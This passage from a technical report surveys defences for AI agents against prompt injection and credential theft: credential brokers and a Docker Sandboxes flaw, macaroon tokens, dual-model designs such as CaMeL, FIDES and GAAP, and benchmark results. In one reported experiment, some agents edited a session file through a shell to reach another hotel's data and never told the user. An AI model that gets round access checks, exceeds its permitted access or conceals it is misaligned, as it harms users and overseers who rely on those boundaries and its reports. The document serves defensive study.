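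In the example in OpenAI's guidance, the proxy adds scoped credentials, which have limited permissions, so an agent that misuses one can do less with it. OpenAI also separates the application key's permissions for managing agent sessions, running the model and managing stored secrets. Claude Code's mask setting, by contrast, leaves the permissions of the user's token unchanged. If a user masks a GitHub token with full write access, commands can't see the token but can still use it to write.

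OpenAI qualifies its advice with "where possible", and the key that connects the environment to its own service is an exception because it stays inside the sandbox.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs, and a proxy on the host adds credentials to their requests. Docker promises that even a fully compromised sandbox contains no real secret to steal. To show why this is useful, Docker describes an August 2025 attack on users of Nx, a build tool with about four million weekly downloads. Attackers published malicious versions that used coding agents already installed on victims' computers to search for files likely to hold secrets. GitGuardian, a company that tracks leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets, of which more than 1,100 still worked when it checked.

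In a Docker sandbox, the agent can read the project folder but not the rest of the developer's home directory, so the same search would have found much less. It would still have found any key the developer kept in the project folder, because a broker protects only credentials that somebody has moved into it.

In *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, the security company Endor Labs disclosed a flaw that its researcher Peyton Kennedy had found in Docker's broker. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can download from third parties. A kit lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive each credential. Since version 0.43.0, released in September, Docker had asked developers to approve these requests and saved the approved domains in a file.

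According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, before sending a credential. It didn't check that list of domains, and it took the destination from the kit's current version. If the kit's publisher later changed the destination, the proxy would send the developer's real key there without prompting the developer. The publisher could also change the sandbox's network allowlist through the kit, so the allowlist provided no independent check.

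Docker's description of the flaw, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, matches this account. Docker recorded the approved destinations "but did not enforce them" for third-party kits.

An earlier version of Docker's documentation shows how the developers may have come to rely on the wrong check. It called the saved approval "only an approval record" and said that an entry for a service was enough to authorise its use. It added that the kit's own rules and network permissions still restricted which requests could carry the credential. They don't protect against a malicious kit, because the attacker writes those rules. The same page said a new prompt would appear if a kit asked for domains that the developer had not approved, but none appeared in Kennedy's test.

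Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation also applies here. A system should check every access against current permissions, and its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. Docker saved the developer's approval, but what the developer had approved could change afterward.

#### Severity

Thirteen built-in integrations used the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested the Anthropic one with a dummy key and a server on the same computer. As of 1 December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

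The severity rating depends on who scores the flaw and which version of CVSS, the standard ten-point scale, they use. Kennedy first gave it 9.3 (critical), then reclassified the attack as local because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit, which lowered the score to 8.2 (high). On the newer version of the scale, Kennedy's score is 6.9 and Docker's is 5.6, both medium. Those two scores differ because Kennedy and Docker disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens.

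The harm to a developer depends mostly on which key is stolen. A stolen model key lets somebody run up charges, while a stolen GitHub token may let them change code. Docker makes stored secrets available to every sandbox by default, so a single kit could misdirect a key that the developer used everywhere.

#### The fix

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on the day of the disclosure. The proxy may now send a credential only to the saved domains. Docker keeps separate lists for API keys and for OAuth tokens, which a service issues when a user signs in. Approval under one list does not count for the other, and an entry with no domains does not count as approval. If a sandbox starts in an automated job, where nobody can answer a prompt, the proxy withholds any credential that lacks approval.

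Updating doesn't recover a key that was already sent to the wrong place, and the logs may not show whether that happened. Docker's log recorded the connection as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had added a key to it. Anyone who ran an unfamiliar kit on an affected version has good reason to replace the keys they approved for it. Endor Labs also recommends reviewing past approvals, according to *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026).

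### Trusting the broker

In the Docker case, the microVM worked and the agent never read the key, but the key could still reach an attacker because the component that held the secrets failed. An operator who installs a broker no longer has to trust everything in the sandbox with credentials, but must trust the broker with all of them and with the decrypted contents of the requests it handles.

A broker's decision about where to send a credential is only as reliable as its source for the list of approved destinations. Claude Code takes this list from the user or an administrator. Docker let a third party propose the destinations and asked the user to approve them, which makes kits easier to share. That can also be safe, but only if the broker checks every request against what the user approved, which Docker's broker did not do.

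The broker also has to keep the credential out of replies to the sandbox, because a service may repeat part of a request in its reply, for instance in an error message. For custom secrets, Docker's proxy searches the response for the real value and several common encodings of it, and masks any match. Docker acknowledges that this cannot guarantee secrecy, because it doesn't cover every type of connection or every way a service might transform a value. Docker has also restricted the proxy to inserting custom secrets only in chosen headers, where it used to replace a placeholder anywhere in a request.

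On a developer's laptop, the real credentials are usually stored on the host. Docker keeps them in the operating system's password store or, on Linux machines without one, in an ordinary file with restricted permissions. It can also run a helper program that fetches a secret when the proxy needs one. Docker tells users to keep these helpers, and any files they load, out of folders that the sandbox can write to. If the agent could edit a helper, the host would run the agent's version, as happened with the project files in Pillar's findings.

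Any flaw that lets an agent read the host's files can also let it bypass the broker. Kennedy had earlier found such a flaw in the command that copies files between a Docker sandbox and the host. According to Faisal, it could expose cloud credentials and SSH keys on the host. Docker completed the fix in version 0.51.0.

Even so, a broker is no worse than leaving the secrets in the sandbox, since any credential that a flaw in the broker might expose would otherwise be in the sandbox's environment, exposed to every command from the start. A broker is also one program with a narrow job, so its developers can test it more thoroughly than everything an agent might run.

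### Macaroons

A broker limits where a credential goes, but what the credential can do there depends on the service that issued it. Most API keys and tokens keep the same permissions for as long as they are valid. If a developer wants to give an agent fewer permissions, the service has to offer a narrower token and somebody has to request it.

Researchers at Google proposed the macaroon, a token whose authority the holder can narrow without asking the service (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014). It is named for its resemblance to the cookies that websites use to recognise a logged-in user. Birgisson and colleagues complained that cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon lists restrictions, called caveats, and the service accepts a request only if it satisfies all of them.

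Hacking Distributed (2014), a computer science blog, gives the example of a start-up that asks for access to a user's account but claims to want only the address book. The user has to trust that claim if the token is a conventional one, but can add a caveat to a macaroon that restricts it to the address book before handing it over.

A macaroon is a capability token, which is unforgeable and grants a specific, limited power to whoever presents it. ("Capability" here does not refer to a model's abilities.) Capability tokens are the opposite of ambient authority, because a request succeeds only if the token sent with it grants the necessary power. In Hardy's example, a user who wanted debugging output would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file. The user had no right to write to the billing file, so they could not have supplied a token for it.

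#### The construction

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and produces a short string, which serves as a signature. Anyone with the key can check the signature by recomputing it. Nobody can feasibly produce the right signature for a new message without the key, and the signature doesn't reveal the key.

The service has a secret key, K, which it never gives out. To issue a macaroon, it chooses an identifier, id, and signs it:

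`sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)`

To add a caveat, the holder signs the text of the caveat, using the current signature as the key:

`sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)`

The new signature then replaces the old one, so the macaroon always consists of the identifier, the caveats in order and only the latest signature.

To check a macaroon, the service looks up K and recomputes the chain from the identifier through all the caveats. If the result matches the macaroon's signature, nobody has altered the list. The service then tests each caveat against the request. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, shows how simple the signature check is by implementing it in a few lines of code.

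#### A token for ten minutes

Suppose that at 14:00 a harness holds an unrestricted macaroon for a code-hosting service, and wants an agent to be able to read one repository for ten minutes. It adds three caveats without contacting the service:

| Step | Text | New signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service issues the macaroon | id = 7 | `sig_0 = HMAC(K, "id = 7")` |
| The harness limits the repository | repository = website | `sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, "repository = website")` |
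| The harness limits the action | action = read | `sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, "action = read")` |
| The harness limits the time | time before 14:10 | `sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, "time before 14:10")` |

The agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and sig_3. At 14:05 it can read a file in the website repository. The service refuses if the agent tries to change that file, read another repository or make any request after 14:10.

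The agent can restrict the macaroon further, perhaps before passing it to a second agent that needs only one folder. It has sig_3, which is all it needs to compute sig_4 for a caveat that limits access to that folder.

The agent can't remove the time limit, however. A macaroon with only the first two caveats needs sig_2 as its signature, and the agent doesn't have sig_2. The harness used sig_2 as the key when it computed sig_3, and the agent can't work back from an HMAC signature to its key. The agent also can't change 14:10 to 18:00, because signing the new text in the same position requires sig_2 as well. Removing or changing either of the other two caveats would require sig_0 or sig_1, which the agent can't recover either.

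The agent could add a fourth caveat that allows requests until 18:00, and the signature would be valid, but the token would still expire at 14:10 because the service requires every caveat to hold. Madden (2024) says that when a token has several expiry times, the earliest one applies.

This protection depends on the agent never seeing a less restricted version of the macaroon. If the harness leaves the original in a file that the agent can read, the agent can use that instead. The harness therefore has to keep the original outside the sandbox, as a broker does with an API key.

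#### Why few services use them

Macaroons work only with services that accept them, so a developer can't turn an ordinary API key into one. A broker, by contrast, can add an existing key to a request without any change to the service. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* describes macaroons as "more talked about than implemented", although Fly.io built its own API tokens as macaroons. Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, and adds that the library most people treat as the standard is quirky and not widely liked.

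The design also makes it risky to share verification, because a service needs K to verify a macaroon, and anyone with K can issue unrestricted macaroons. The design therefore suits a single company that runs its own service better than a group of companies that don't fully trust each other.

Madden shows how to fit macaroons into OAuth, the standard that many services already use for access tokens. A caveat can contain a standard OAuth restriction, such as an expiry time or a permitted set of actions, and the server that issued the token takes the caveats into account when another service checks with it whether the token is valid. This reduces the changes needed, but the company that runs the server still has to support this use of macaroons.

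### Misusing a power that the agent can't read

An agent steered by injected text can still use a credential that is hidden from it. Docker, for example, keeps a developer's private SSH key on the host. Programs in the sandbox can ask the host to sign something with the key but can't read or copy it. Developers use such signatures to show that they wrote a change to the code. If an attacker steers the agent into making a harmful change, the host may sign it as the developer's work, producing a genuine signature without revealing the key.

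The usual reply is to hide the credential and also limit what it can do. In the issue-sorting job, the maintainers could supply the repository token in several ways. The table applies when the broker works correctly and, for the last row, when the hosting service also accepts macaroons.

| How the job gets its token | Can an attacker copy the token? | What the token allows | How long it is useful to an attacker |
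| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the environment | Yes | Changing code and labels | Until the maintainers revoke it |
| Through a broker | No | Changing code and labels | While the job runs |
| Through a broker, with fewer permissions | No | Reading code and changing labels | While the job runs |
| As the ten-minute macaroon | Yes | Reading one repository | Ten minutes at most |

In the second row, hiding the token stops an attacker from stealing it, but a hostile issue report could still lead the agent to change the project's code. Only the setups in the third and fourth rows prevent that. The macaroon in the last row would need a different caveat in place of "action = read" before the job could apply labels.

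Limits on destination, action and time aren't equally effective against a steered agent. A time limit is most useful against a stolen token, and helps less against a steered agent because the agent can copy an entire repository in ten minutes. A destination limit stops the broker from sending the credential to an attacker's server, but it offers little protection when the attacker has an account on the approved service, as the Claude Cowork and GitHub cases showed.

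Limits on actions protect best here because the service refuses the harmful request. They work only if the service offers fine enough permissions and the task doesn't need the dangerous permission. For example, an agent that publishes packages must have permission to publish. The Managed Agents team's objection to narrow scopes is a reason to also keep the token out of the sandbox, but it doesn't justify giving the token broad permissions.

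Within those limits, the agent can still apply a wrong label or read a file for the wrong reason. The broker and the service receive only the request, which looks the same whether the maintainers' instructions or a stranger's issue report prompted it.

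## What do dual-model designs separate that a sandbox does not?

A sandbox, like a broker, cannot detect whose text prompted a command, so it treats all commands within its limits the same way. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model, but still lets that model both read the app's data and act on it.

In dual-model designs, one model plans the tool calls and never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but cannot call tools. A hostile email can mislead the second model without adding a step to the first one's plan. However, the planned steps often need values from the untrusted text, such as an address, and an attacker can tamper with those. Later systems check the values too, but this usually prevents the agent from doing some tasks it could otherwise do.

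### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the design for assistants that handle email and other private data. It has a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which processes untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores the results. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

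1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`.
2. The controller does so, but tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`, and the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2`, again without showing it to the privileged model.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `VAR2` to the user.

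Instructions hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but they never reach a model that could act on them. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's results stay hidden from the privileged model. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it on.

The issue-sorting job could use that exception. A quarantined model would read the report and answer "bug" or "documentation", and ordinary code would apply the label. A hostile report could still receive the wrong label, but it could not cause a shell command to run. But the agent could no longer read the report and then decide what to search for in the project's code.

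Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary shown to the user could also persuade them to paste private data into an attacker's website.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described another weakness of dual-model designs. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. Injected text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

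### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but these capabilities are tags attached to data, not capability tokens like macaroons.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
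2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which can be required to return a particular type of answer, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. It also keeps track of which values came from which others, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is itself untrusted.
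4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The final check is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
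address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the policy lets the assistant email a document only to people who may already read it. The tags before the last line could then be:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| notes | A file that other people can edit | The user and Bob |
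| name | The notes | The user and Bob |
| address | The notes | The user and Bob |
| document | The user's drive, selected by a name from the notes | The user and Bob |

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the address belongs to Bob and the email goes out without asking the user. If injected text has substituted another address, that address's owner is not a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user about it.

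The protection depends heavily on the policy. Willison gives the example of a stricter rule that allows email only to trusted recipients. Bob's real address also came from the notes, so the interpreter would have to prompt the user about it unless the user had already approved it. By contrast, the policy based on readers would not catch injected text that named a different document Bob was also allowed to read, and Bob would receive the wrong document.

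CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could serve as the quarantined model. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the notes.

### How many tasks CaMeL can still complete

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office workspace, travel, banking and Slack settings. AgentDojo also injects instructions into the data and measures both how often an agent completes its task and how often an attack succeeds. In a passage that Willison quotes, they wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later measurements support the claim about security but also show a large drop in task completion.

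*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defences on the banking, Slack and travel tasks, using both AgentDojo's fixed attacks and attacks that adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. If its policies are right, rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, not how the text is worded. But on four of the five models tested, CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence.

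*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which the agent must revise its plan midway, for instance because a service unexpectedly asks for a one-time code. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Benchmark | Model | No defence | CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
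| AgentDojo, three settings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| AgentDojo, three settings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% |

The zeros follow almost directly from CaMeL's design, because it writes its program before seeing any results and every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn either, but that is weak evidence of security because CaMeL completed no tasks. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, since Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as needing a change of plan. Most people's work probably falls between the two.

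Fixed attacks can be a misleading test. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past it. The loss on Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore be easier to justify than it first looks, even though the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence.

A newer model does not necessarily help CaMeL complete more tasks. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6-Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 in their comparison.

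CaMeL is least suited to tasks that are also among the most dangerous for an undefended agent. Some requests, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address", let outside text decide what the agent does. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases with such requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more specific request. CaMeL can't plan for these requests because the instructions it needs are in text that the privileged model must not read.

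### Building narrower agents

One response is to stop trying to secure agents that can do anything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, but that agents built for one application can. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply it to different degrees:

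| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
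| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted data only through variables | The values in the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values in the program, within any policy |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the prompt was removed |

The last pattern is for cases where the user's own prompt contains the injection, perhaps because the user copied it from a website.

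Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the patterns with ten case studies rather than benchmark results. One is a coding agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes changes. In the safest design they consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters per name, and the coding agent receives only that list. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the conversion also removes explanations and examples, which programmers often need.

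Another case study, of an assistant that organises files, shows why shell commands are hard to secure this way. Even if the assistant commits in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving files, injected text could lead it to put sensitive files on a public network drive. A fixed plan restricts an agent much less when its steps are flexible commands than when they are narrow tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend replacing general shell commands with tools that do only what the agent needs.

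### FIDES and plans that can change

Microsoft's FIDES aims to keep the agent general and let it revise its plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of the same Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program at the start, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time and can see any results that are safe to show it.

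Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how FIDES decides what is safe. Each piece of data has two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a summary of both are:

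`{Ann, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}`

FIDES checks policies based on these labels before it calls a tool. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The operator can apply either or both policies to each tool and make exceptions for particular values. An email tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

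In an ordinary agent, the first policy would soon stop most work, because one untrusted email in the conversation would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted parts of a result in variables and showing the planning model only the rest. For example, the model might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model can read the emails and answer yes or no, and FIDES reveals that answer to the planning model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker could create a false meeting but couldn't fit new instructions into a yes-or-no answer. The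 policy must accept untrusted data when it is only a yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo but left out these restricted answers because most of the tasks didn't need them. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
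| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks explain why no attacks succeeded, since none succeeded against the ordinary agent either once the checks were on. Hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under those checks. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and about 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, which reasons at greater length before answering. In the travel tasks, switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% to 68%.

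The zeros in the table need qualification. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers examined them and ruled them out. More importantly, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a sensible way to test whether the checks work, but a real operator has to decide which data to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

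FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer confidential information from the sequence, much as in Lampson's covert channels. Blocking those inferences would mean barring the agent from almost any tool with visible effects once it had read something confidential.

### Protecting the data instead of the plan

Stanley and colleagues designed an execution environment, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), to keep private data from going to people or services that the user hasn't approved, even if an attacker completely controls the model. It isn't meant to protect the agent's decisions, so nobody has to label data as trusted or untrusted.

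In GAAP, the user keeps private details, such as a date of birth or a password, in a database and refers to them by name, so a request might contain "my age" instead of the number. The model writes a plan using those names, and GAAP's interpreter fills in the values and tracks where they go. Before a tool call sends an item to somebody new, GAAP prompts the user and can save the answer for next time.

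GAAP also keeps a log of what it has disclosed. If the agent gives an airline the user's passport number during check-in, the airline's confirmation may contain the number. When the user later asks the agent to email the confirmation to a friend, GAAP can use the log to detect that the email might disclose the passport number. An ordinary approval prompt would leave the user to notice the risk.

With the user's permission, GAAP can show results to the model and let it write a new plan, while still tracking any private data in them. This makes it much better than CaMeL at open-ended tasks. Using GPT-5.6-Sol, GAAP completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent on AgentDojo and about 10% fewer on AgentDyn. The researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the figures reflect how GAAP's way of planning affects task completion, but not how refused permissions would.

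A separate privacy test used seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. GAAP blocked every disclosure. All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against an undefended agent, and five succeeded on at least some tasks against an agent that needed a second model's approval for its tool calls. With permissions enforced, GAAP failed two more of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent.

GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, compared with 28 seconds for the undefended agent, and cost 2.9 times as much to run. Much of the extra cost came from planning for several possible outcomes when only one would occur.

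An injected instruction can still succeed if it discloses nothing. GAAP would not stop an agent from deleting files, for example. In the issue-sorting job, it might keep a token from leaking but would not by itself prevent a harmful change to the project's code. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for personal assistants that use tools with well-defined inputs, and note that the shell scripts coding agents improvise are harder to analyse.

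### Policies and approvals

All of these systems need someone to write their rules. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to specify and update security policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he finds it difficult himself after two decades of work on application security. GAAP builds its permissions from the user's answers, but it also relies on descriptions of what each tool discloses and returns. If a description wrongly says that a service never returns a password, GAAP may fail to track the password when the service returns it.

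When no rule settles a case, CaMeL and GAAP ask the user. People who get too many such requests tend to approve them all, as Debenedetti and colleagues warn and as Anthropic found with Claude Code. In a test of 100 tasks, GAAP's saved permissions reduced requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. One task went from 57 requests to 7, which is still a lot to read carefully. GAAP also applies a saved approval to later tasks until the user revokes it, even if the user gave it carelessly.

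The tests don't show how well people would make these decisions. In GAAP's evaluation, preset permissions covered many requests and the researchers handled the rest. The code for FIDES and GAAP is public, but the results for CaMeL, FIDES and GAAP all come from benchmarks. Li and colleagues concluded from their tests, which included CaMeL but not FIDES or GAAP, that nearly all existing defences were far from ready for real-world use.

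### The machine underneath

Splitting the models does not reduce the authority of the program that carries out their plan. CaMeL's interpreter has to call tools that need credentials. GAAP runs in the same environment as the harness, often on the user's computer, and its database may contain passwords. A flaw in either program could expose these secrets even if the planning model never read hostile text.

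Some tools also run untrusted code. If a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests, the planning model can correctly plan that step without reading any untrusted text. But a hostile test could read every file and environment variable available to the process that runs it. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, because the code can do it without influencing either model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore treat sandboxing as a basic practice for every agent, whichever of their patterns it follows.

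## Which failures would each approach have stopped?

A builder can combine scrubbing, isolation, a broker and a split model, but each takes effort or rules out some tasks, so it matters which failures each would prevent. Almost nobody has tested this directly. The closest test is a controlled experiment in *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) on agents that never hold the credential they use. Otherwise, the main evidence is the disclosed failures, from whose causes we can make a reasoned guess about what would have helped.

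### One user, three hotels

Baig and colleagues studied software that keeps many hotels' data in one database. In such software, a tool commonly takes the hotel's number as an argument, and the server checks that the user may see that hotel's data. This is safe when an ordinary program supplies the number, but an agent chooses the number based on everything it has read, which may include an attacker's text. Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy, after Hardy's confused deputy. The agent has more authority than the request needs, its choices can vary between identical runs, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

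In the experiment, the user had access to three hotels and was working on one. Only the tool server held the database credential, much as a broker would. The researchers compared three versions of the tools:

- Version A took a hotel number, and the server accepted any of the user's three hotels.
- Version B had no such argument, and the server read the current hotel from a session file.
- Version C was version A with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

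The experiment consisted of 373 trials with eight model configurations. Some trials used a plausible request to compare the current hotel with another. Others used a fake system directive in the user's message, or an instruction hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. A few were harmless controls. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed another hotel's data reaching the agent.

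With the comparison request, version A leaked in 26 of 41 trials (63%, 95% confidence interval 48% to 76%). The other 15 trials all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which declined. Whenever a model did request the other hotel's data, the server supplied it, so hiding the database credential made no difference. Whether this is a leak is debatable, since a manager of three hotels might well want the comparison. The server could not check whether the manager wanted it and would have answered an injected request in the same way.

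In version B, the server never accepted a call for another hotel in 56 trials with the comparison request. But 12 agents got the data anyway by using a shell to change or replace the session file, and none told the user. Eleven of these were in the 13 Gemini 3.1 Pro trials, and one was in the 13 GPT-5.4-mini trials. The researchers' first detector caught only five of the 12. It looked for a different file, so it missed the seven agents that had edited the original.

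The hotel company's real system cryptographically signs this information, and its server rejected altered and unsigned tokens in a separate test. The 12 leaks therefore came from a weakness in the test setup. Other builders could easily make the same mistake. A file that defines what an agent may access is as sensitive as a credential if the agent can write to it.

All 12 agents had a shell, so Baig and colleagues tested whether shell access affected the results. They ran Claude Opus 5 on version B with the same prompts and tools, 15 times with a shell and file access and 15 times without. It leaked in none of the trials, with a confidence interval of 0% to 20% for each group. This is weak evidence about shells because Claude had not altered the file in any other trial either, so removing the shell had nothing to prevent. Testing Gemini would have been more informative, but its harness could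 not connect to the tools in the way this comparison required.

### Why a model's refusals are not a boundary

The two injection attacks show how much resistance varies between models. This table covers only version A, because the other versions could hide whether a model would comply.

| Model | Fake system directive | Hidden guest note | Total leaks | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
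| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 26 | 0% to 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 18 of 36 | 34% to 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 27 of 36 | 59% to 86% |
| GPT-5.6, three models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 30 | 0% to 11% |

Of 132 trials, including two each for two small open models, 46 leaked (35%, with an interval of 27% to 43%). OpenAI's newer models did far better than its older one, but the older one was a "mini" version, so size may explain part of the gap.

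Baig and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance can't serve as an authorisation boundary. Resistance depends on the provider, the release and the type of attack, so a company that switches models may get a very different failure rate without changing its own code. Testing can't rule out failure either, since "passing n trials bounds a rate and not a possibility". Version C had no leaks in 33 trials with the comparison request, which is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10%. Version B gives the agent no way to name another hotel through the tool.

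The instruction in version C is still worth having. Claude leaked in all 18 comparison trials with version A and in none of the 18 with version C. The researchers also found no leaks in 108 injection trials with versions B and C. But that result is little evidence about the tools, because only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models took part in those trials, and they had refused the same attacks with version A.

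Defences that try to make models refuse have also done poorly against persistent attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, reviewed by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Human attackers from a competition with 500 participants got past all 12.

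### Twelve disclosed cases

The table below shows whether each of four arrangements would have stopped the failures described so far and two older Claude Code flaws. Rashidi confirmed both flaws in the US government's vulnerability database. They took effect after a user opened a project but before the user decided whether to trust it. One let the project's code run, and the other let a hostile project send out data, including Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65.

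In both isolation columns, the whole agent runs behind a boundary like those in the published cases, with an egress allowlist. The agent's credentials are inside the boundary in the isolation-only column and outside it in the column that adds a broker. In the dual-model column, the tools keep their usual access.

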